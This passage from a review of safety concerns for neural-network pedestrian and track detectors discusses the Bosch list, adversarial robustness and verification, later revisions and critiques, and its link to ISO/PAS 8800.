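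For natural disturbances, Willers and colleagues rely mainly on targeted tests, field data and retraining. The KI Absicherung partners later turned this into a chain of evidence, which Hüger outlined in 2021. They started with a requirement that the detector perform well enough under reasonable disturbances, and derived those disturbances from the ODD, the data and the sensor specifications. The metric was performance on corrupted images, and one measure was AugMix, a training method.

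AugMix applies several random series of simple changes to a training image and blends the results with the original. An extra loss term penalises the network if its predictions for the original and blended versions differ. The partners then tested the network on 14 kinds of corruption that it had not seen in training, a stricter test because the network could not have memorised them. Hüger reports improved robustness, and the measured improvement serves as evidence in the safety case. As with other simulated tests, developers still have to show that the results hold on the road.

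#### Choosing a threat model

With adversarial examples, an attacker causes the problem deliberately. Willers and colleagues want developers to specify a threat model, an assumption about what an attacker can do, before choosing a defence (MA-4). Without one, "robust" has no clear meaning, because every detector fails if an attacker can change the image without limit.

Most research assumed that the attacker could alter pixel values within a limit ε. Willers and colleagues consider this threat probably negligible for cars, because the attacker would need access to the image data inside the vehicle. They worry more about physical changes to the scene, such as stickers on objects, which require no such access and can affect every car that passes. No threat model suits every case, so Willers and colleagues want developers to justify the model they choose until standards define one for driving.

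#### Training against the worst case

Willers and colleagues note that researchers had quickly broken many defences, including some that transformed the image before the network saw it. They name two approaches that had held up to some extent. The more flexible one is adversarial training, which solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part looks for the change δ, within the budget, that causes the largest loss L for image x with label y. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. In practice, an algorithm approximates the inner part in small steps and is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Developers can replace the pixel budget with another threat model, such as rotations or stickers.

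Robustness of this kind can lower accuracy on unaltered images. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to an object detector on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Average precision rose from below 2 to between 15 and 38 under six attacks, but fell from 78.7 to 64.1 on unaltered images.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On clean images, the adversarially trained classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one, but the exact matches alone still showed average losses of 4 to 14 points.

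A car meets ordinary pedestrians every day but may never meet an attacker, so a large loss of performance on clean images could easily make the car less safe overall. Abrecht and colleagues add that adversarial training may reduce robustness to some natural disturbances.

Newer methods can reduce the loss of performance on clean images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two networks that recognise a location from a photograph. Every version produced by ordinary adversarial training lost at least five points on clean images, whereas the new method reached robust scores of 47.3 on one network and 55.3 on the other while losing less than five.

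Lébé and colleagues limit how strongly a network can react to any change. They build most of its layers so that the output moves by at most a fixed multiple L of the change in the input:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

On KITTI, one version scored 80.0 on clean images, about the same as the standard detector's 79.8. Under an attack on the positions of the boxes, it scored 63.8 and the standard detector scored 27.5. But on Pascal VOC, the same version lost 13.6 points on clean images. The experiments by Lébé and colleagues and the classifiers in Bunzel's comparison all involve small pixel changes, the threat that Willers and colleagues rank lowest for cars, so they provide little evidence about stickers.

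#### Proofs for single images

The other approach gives a guarantee. It encloses everything the network's units could output under any permitted change to the image in a larger, simpler (convex) shape, then calculates the worst result anywhere in that shape. If that result is correct, no permitted change can cause an error. If it is wrong, the check is inconclusive, because the worst point may be one that no permitted change can produce. Willers and colleagues write that the method gives lower bounds on the loss, but protection requires an upper bound, a level the loss cannot exceed under any permitted change. They name much longer training as the main drawback.

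Scale is still a serious obstacle. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools that try to prove properties of networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included an object detector, but its designers had replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 × 52 pixels. A 1920 × 1080 camera image has about 770 times as many pixels. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. They add that many tools assume exact arithmetic while real networks use rounded numbers, so results very close to a boundary can change with the software.

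Existing tools can prove only local robustness for object detectors, according to *Perception with Guarantees* (2026). A larger network would not remove this basic limitation. A proof covers one image and small changes to it, so the next frame needs a new proof. The proof also does not show that the detector's original answer was right.

Willers and colleagues also mention separate networks that detect attacks and warn the rest of the system. An attacker can target these networks too, so developers would need to show that they are robust.

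### How the remedies match the concerns

The paper ends with a table that assigns the ten mitigation approaches to the nine concerns, shown here with shortened names:

| Safety concern | Mitigation approaches |
|---|---|
| SC-1: unrepresentative data | data acquisition strategy (MA-1), reliable confidence (MA-2), testing (MA-5), analysis of test results (MA-6), labelling guidelines (MA-8) |
| SC-2: change over time | reliable confidence (MA-2), continuous learning and updating (MA-10) |
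| SC-3: incomprehensible behaviour | gray-box methods (MA-3) |
| SC-4: rare critical situations | data acquisition strategy (MA-1), reliable confidence (MA-2), testing (MA-5), analysis of test results (MA-6), continuous learning and updating (MA-10) |
| SC-5: unreliable confidence | reliable confidence (MA-2), gray-box methods (MA-3), testing (MA-5) |
| SC-6: brittleness | reliable confidence (MA-2), threat models and defences (MA-4), testing (MA-5), analysis of test results (MA-6), continuous learning and updating (MA-10) |
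| SC-7: poor separation of test data | data partitioning guidelines (MA-7) |
| SC-8: faulty labels | labelling guidelines (MA-8) |
| SC-9: metrics that ignore danger | safety-related evaluation (MA-9) |

The table includes three links that the text neither mentions nor explains: testing as a remedy for unreliable confidence, analysis of test results for unrepresentative data, and continuous updating for brittleness. All three are plausible. For instance, developers need labelled test data to measure calibration.

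The number of remedies listed for a concern is a poor guide to how well the concern is covered. Reliable confidence is a remedy in five of the nine rows, and the experiments with disturbed data suggest that confidence becomes less reliable when conditions change. Unfamiliar weather could therefore weaken a remedy for several concerns at once. Common cause analysis should reveal this kind of dependence.

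Four concerns have only one remedy each. For faulty labels and poorly separated test data, that remedy addresses the cause, because developers can correct labels and keep similar frames in the same split. Gray-box methods, by contrast, leave most of the network's workings obscure, and the paper's own inventory describes them as limited. Abrecht and colleagues observe that because the network is incomprehensible, engineers must mostly rely on testing it statistically as a black box. The argument about SC-3 then depends largely on test data, and therefore on how well developers have dealt with the concerns about data.

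## How the list was used, criticised and revised, 2020 to 2026

Willers and colleagues end their paper by asking when a developer has done enough about a concern, which they could not answer. Many of their remedies produce a score, such as a calibration error, and someone has to decide which score is good enough. Often nobody can derive that threshold analytically, so Willers and colleagues wanted standards bodies to collect experience and agree on suitable processes and thresholds.

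Suppose society accepts one overlooked pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, and a car has a camera detector and a radar. The car overlooks someone only if both do:

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(radar misses | detector misses)

Suppose the camera's detector and the radar together are allowed to miss one pedestrian in 100,000. If the radar misses one person in 1,000, independently of the detector, the detector can miss up to 1% of pedestrians. But the two may both tend to miss people crouching behind parked cars. If the radar misses one in ten of the people the detector misses, the detector's limit falls to 0.01%. The limit therefore changes by a factor of 100 depending on how often the radar misses people the detector has missed, which engineers can estimate only from many joint tests. The overall limit of one in 100,000 is a social choice and can't be calculated.

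### Three lists in one project

KI Absicherung used the concerns to structure its safety argument and to decide which methods to develop. According to Hüger, the project's list of "DNN-specific safety concerns" drew on the Bosch paper and two others from 2020. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger had identified the insufficiencies of DNNs as a lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. Schwalbe and colleagues had identified them as black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability.

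These two lists mostly describe properties that a finished network lacks, while the Bosch list is meant to identify causes. A detector may generalise badly because nobody recorded people with umbrellas, because electric scooters appeared after training, or because annotators overlooked distant pedestrians. Each cause needs a different remedy, though the symptom is the same. Engineers can use a list of missing properties to decide what to measure and a list of causes to decide what to change.

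The distinction is blurry, though, because the Bosch list also includes brittleness and incomprehensible behaviour, which are hard to tell apart from missing robustness and explainability. The Bosch list has no counterpart to efficiency, although a correct answer can come too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres while a slow detector spends half a second on an image.

The three lists share contributors, so they do not independently confirm each other. Raafatnia co-wrote the Bosch paper and the one by Schwalbe and colleagues, Sämann worked on the Schwalbe paper and the third paper, and Schlicht reviewed the Bosch paper before publication.

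The partners then needed evidence that their remedies worked. They organised this in "evidence workstreams", small teams from machine learning and safety engineering, with four roles. A method developer builds a remedy, a data engineer manages the dataset, a test engineer specifies the tests, and a safety engineer checks that the results are valid evidence for the safety case. The work proceeds as follows:

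1. The method developer and the safety engineer keep a catalogue of possible remedies for each insufficiency and rank them.
2. The test engineer designs tests of effectiveness, and the data engineer checks whether the data allow a statistically significant result.
3. The team implements the highest-ranked remedies and compares them.
4. An effective remedy goes into the system, and its test results go into the safety case. If a remedy fails, the team combines it with others or takes a new one from the catalogue.

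Hüger reported in September 2021 that the project was developing and evaluating about 80 such mechanisms. If all 80 were useless but each had a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, about four would pass. Teams that keep testing mechanisms until one passes therefore need fresh data to confirm the result.

In one example from the project, analysts plotted how well a network detected each pedestrian against the pedestrian's size in the image. The network generally detected larger pedestrians better, so the analysts looked at the images of large pedestrians it had detected poorly. Some of them showed people on bicycles. This gave the analysts a specific weakness to test for, which an average score would not have revealed.

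The partners also tried to define acceptable performance. One example criterion requires a "remaining accuracy rate" of 95%, with the errors spread evenly across scenarios. The rate is the share of inputs for which the detector is correct and its confidence exceeds a set level, such as 70%. The other 5% could be low-confidence outputs, which allow the car to slow down, or confident errors, which give no warning, so a safety case would need a separate limit for confident errors. Both percentages are illustrative, and in 2022 the partners still called defining an acceptable residual risk an open challenge.

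The project's survey of methods, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, 2021), has 41 authors and focuses on remedies. In 2023, after the project had ended, Schwalbe, then at the car-parts supplier Continental, used the definition of a safety concern to sort safety methods by the concern they address, the part of the system they change and the stage of development at which they apply.

### An objection from Tampere

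Germi and Rahtu (2022), in *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*, complained that existing lists were either vague and impractical or shallow and incomplete. The abstract doesn't identify the lists, but the full paper, reprinted in Germi's dissertation, *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Bakhshi Germi, 2024), names the Bosch paper and papers by Schwalbe and colleagues and by Wozniak and colleagues. Germi and Rahtu object that some of the goals in these papers come with no explanation of how to achieve them or what to do if they cannot be achieved. They also call the lists incomplete, but they don't specify which goals are vague or which concerns are missing.

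The charge of vagueness is partly fair. Willers and colleagues tell developers to sample an autoencoder's compressed space "in a suitable manner" without saying what would be suitable. But they name concrete techniques for most concerns and usually state their limits.

Germi and Rahtu's own list has seven concerns, arranged by stage of development. They discuss the weaknesses of each remedy and, in most cases, add a backup plan:

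| Stage | Concern | Backup plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data omit things the network will meet | Several models with different remedies vote on the result |
| Training | Data have a different distribution from the real world | Store inputs from operation, then replace old training data |
| Training | Too few data, or noisy labels | Build a more realistic simulator |
| Training | Ill-matched network architecture | None |
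| Evaluation | Unsuitable metrics and benchmarks | Companies jointly fund an outside body to develop them |
| Evaluation | Black-box behaviour | Use safety-case arguments |
| Operation | Defective hardware | Clean up the image, and reject doubtful outputs |

The architecture entry adds something new, because the Bosch list has nothing about how developers choose and build a network. The hardware entry is a more doubtful addition, because ISO 26262 already covers broken cameras and processors, as Germi and Rahtu acknowledge, and SOTIF analysis assumes a system without such faults.

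Germi and Rahtu's list is also incomplete, because it has no entry for test images that resemble the training images, a problem that can invalidate the results of every other test. Several of their backup plans are no more specific than the goals they criticise, and their plan for black-box behaviour returns to safety cases, which Willers and colleagues wrote their list to support. They also do not say how well a remedy must work before a developer can stop.

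The number of concerns in such a list depends partly on how its authors group them. The paper has seven. The slides for the talk by Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu show nine, because they separate metrics from benchmarks and add a hostile environment as a concern. The dissertation has eight, because it recombines metrics and benchmarks but keeps the hostile environment separate.

### From nine concerns to fourteen

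The Bosch team published its own revision in 2024. Abrecht and colleagues kept six concerns largely as they were, extended three into six, and added two. They also sorted all fourteen into four categories:

| Category | Revised concern | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Limits on specifying the ODD | SC-1 |
| | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | SC-1 |
| | Distribution shift over time | SC-2 |
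| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage between training and test data | SC-7 |
| | Insufficient labelling quality | SC-8 |
| | Susceptibility to data biases | SC-1 |
| | Domain mismatch | SC-1 |
| DNN characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of model building | New |
| | Difficulty of quantifying uncertainty | SC-5 |
| | Brittleness | SC-6 |
| | Incomprehensibility | SC-3 |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New |
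| | Performance evaluation that ignores safety | SC-9 |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases | SC-4 |

Most of the list's growth comes from splitting SC-1, the concern that the data do not match real driving conditions, into four concerns that different people need to address. The first is that nobody can fully describe the ODD, whatever the budget. The second is insufficient coverage, which more recording can reduce. The third is bias, which can arise from the developers' own choices. For example, adding images of wheelchair users can change how well the network detects other people. The fourth is domain mismatch, which arises when the development data come from a simulator, or from a different camera or region than the data the car will process.

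Abrecht and colleagues admit that some of the fourteen concerns still overlap. For example, software that detects drift can help with both domain mismatch and change over time. They list these two concerns separately because developers can control which camera they use but not what appears on the road next year.

#### Opening up the training process

Abrecht and colleagues criticise the 2020 paper for treating training as a black box, because it examined the training data and the resulting network but not the decisions made in between. The new concern about model building covers those decisions, including the choice of architecture, training data and loss function.

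Safety engineers often describe risk as exposure times severity. Ordinary training accounts for exposure, because frequent situations contribute more images to the loss, but it ignores severity. With the usual loss, mistaking a person for road costs the same as mistaking a bus for a truck, provided the correct class gets the same probability. Developers can add a weight wᵢ for each example:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

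If the network gives the correct class, person, a probability of 0.1, a weight of 10 for people raises the loss from about 2.3 to 23. Showing the network each image of a person ten times has a similar effect.

Such a change may also make the detector report people who are not there, and the car may then brake without reason. Abrecht and colleagues therefore want developers to justify each design decision, such as the weight of 10 in this example, and to provide evidence about its possible side effects.

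#### What people want, write down and get

The other new concern is that what people intend a system to do, what they specify, and what developers build can all differ. Because nobody programs a DNN's behaviour line by line, two networks can achieve the same test score and have different hidden weaknesses. One might depend on seeing a pedestrian's head and the other on seeing the legs. If the test set contains few umbrellas hiding heads and few parked cars hiding legs, developers cannot tell from the score which network they have.

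Abrecht and colleagues include specification as a concern because they want system, safety and machine learning engineers to work on it together, though they acknowledge the objection that it belongs to general systems engineering. The four categories are also meant to help these teams work together, by indicating which one should take the lead. The changes reflect feedback from engineers and safety experts, but Abrecht and colleagues report no trial comparing the new list with the old one.

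They also narrowed the definition of a safety concern to a source of a functional insufficiency, leaving out characteristics that only make safety hard to assess. This is tidier but does not fit every item on the list. For example, a metric that ignores distance prevents developers from noticing that a detector misses people close enough to be at risk, but it does not cause the detector to miss them. The older definition covers such cases better.

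#### No remedies, and a narrower scope

The revision leaves out the ten mitigation approaches. Abrecht and colleagues argue that several projects can share a list of problems, but a remedy has to suit a particular system and task. One remedy may also address several concerns, and the same wrong output may need different remedies depending on its cause. For example, a car may fail to detect a stop sign because someone put an adversarial sticker on it, or because the training data lacked that type of sign.

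This makes the list easier to reuse but moves it further from the question of thresholds. Abrecht and colleagues compare it with the risk management framework of the American standards institute NIST, whose four functions are map, measure, manage and govern. Their list mainly serves the map function, which identifies risks in context. They refer to ISO 21448 for an acceptable level of remaining risk. That standard requires developers to validate the level and monitor it in the field.

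The revision covers networks that learn from labelled data and produce detailed outputs such as object positions. This includes variants that generate part of their own training signal. The 2020 definition of a DNN included recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, but the revision excludes them. It also assumes that the car's sensors and intended use stay the same.

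Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end driving, in which a single network can turn sensor data into driving commands, needs further analysis. Such a system may have no separate pedestrian detector whose misses engineers can count. Concerns about data and rare situations would still apply, but the network's commands also affect the sensor data it receives next, and a fixed set of labelled images does not capture that effect.

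### Pass-or-fail requirements for a driverless train

The most direct attempt to turn concerns into decisions comes from the railway sector. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), written mainly by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, takes its definition of a safety concern from the Bosch paper and cites it as the initial list. Its case study uses an expanded list that Schnitzer and other colleagues had published earlier in 2024.

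In their four-step method, a team selects the concerns that apply to its system, breaks each one down into specific goals, writes pass/fail requirements, and then measures and improves the system until it passes. A table links each concern to the related development stages, requirements and remedies so that an auditor can find gaps.

The example network, for a driverless regional train, marks the camera pixels that belong to the track. Schnitzer and colleagues measure it by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the network's marking and the correct marking, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the track covers 10,000 pixels and the network marks 9,000 of them plus 500 others, the IoU is 9,000 / 10,500, or 0.86.

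For "lack of robustness", they set three goals. The first is to argue that adversarial attacks are irrelevant to this train. The second is to show that the detector copes with difficult conditions from the ODD: sensor noise, poor lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. The third is to search for weaknesses nobody had listed.

For the listed conditions, engineers alter real images, for example by changing the brightness, to create a test set Dᵢ for each condition i. The requirement is

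PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i

where PI is the performance indicator, such as mean IoU, and vᵢ is the threshold for that condition. A separate threshold for each condition prevents good results in rain from compensating for bad ones in poor light, but averages can still hide failures within a condition. If 95 foggy images score 0.85 and five score 0.25, the mean is 0.82. The detector passes a threshold of 0.80, although it has lost most of the track in five images.

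The altered images must also be realistic enough, and Schnitzer and colleagues propose two checks for artificial data. The network should perform about equally well on real and artificial images, and its internal activations should be similar on both. A network that performs badly on both kinds of image could pass these checks, so they are useful only if good performance is also required.

Schnitzer and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks because the project's risk analysis rated the chance of someone designing one for this train as negligible. They add that researchers still dispute the benefit of testing and hardening a network against such attacks. Here they require a written argument that a team of safety, AI and railway experts approves.

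This follows the advice of Willers and colleagues to justify a threat model case by case. However, they dismissed only changes to individual pixels, while the exclusion also covers patterns placed in the image. A railway may well differ from a public road in this respect, but the case study's short argument does not distinguish between the two kinds of attack.

Schnitzer and colleagues say that experts should set each threshold vᵢ according to how likely and how severe the condition is, but they give no values for the train. They also don't specify what share of labels a person must review or how many experts must approve a design. They report no test results for the track detector, so the case study demonstrates a way of organising evidence but doesn't establish whether the detector is safe.

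They warn that fixed thresholds for one component could create false confidence, because the effect on the whole train may be unclear. Passing every requirement would not establish how likely the train is to cause harm. They list the choice of thresholds as a subject for future research, almost five years after Willers and colleagues left it open. The newer method does make each threshold explicit, so an auditor can challenge it.

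### The link to ISO/PAS 8800

Willers and colleagues had looked to standards for an answer. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues, writing before its publication, state in their abstract that safety concerns had already inspired it. Later in the paper, they say more cautiously that they want to inform practitioners so that upcoming standards can consider the concerns. They do not identify any clause or definition that came from the list.

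It is plausible that the list had some influence on the ISO standard for AI safety in road vehicles. Hüger mentioned a proposal for such a document in a 2021 talk, so the idea was under discussion while the German car industry was using the list in KI Absicherung. But this overlap in time does not show which ideas entered the standard or who brought them.
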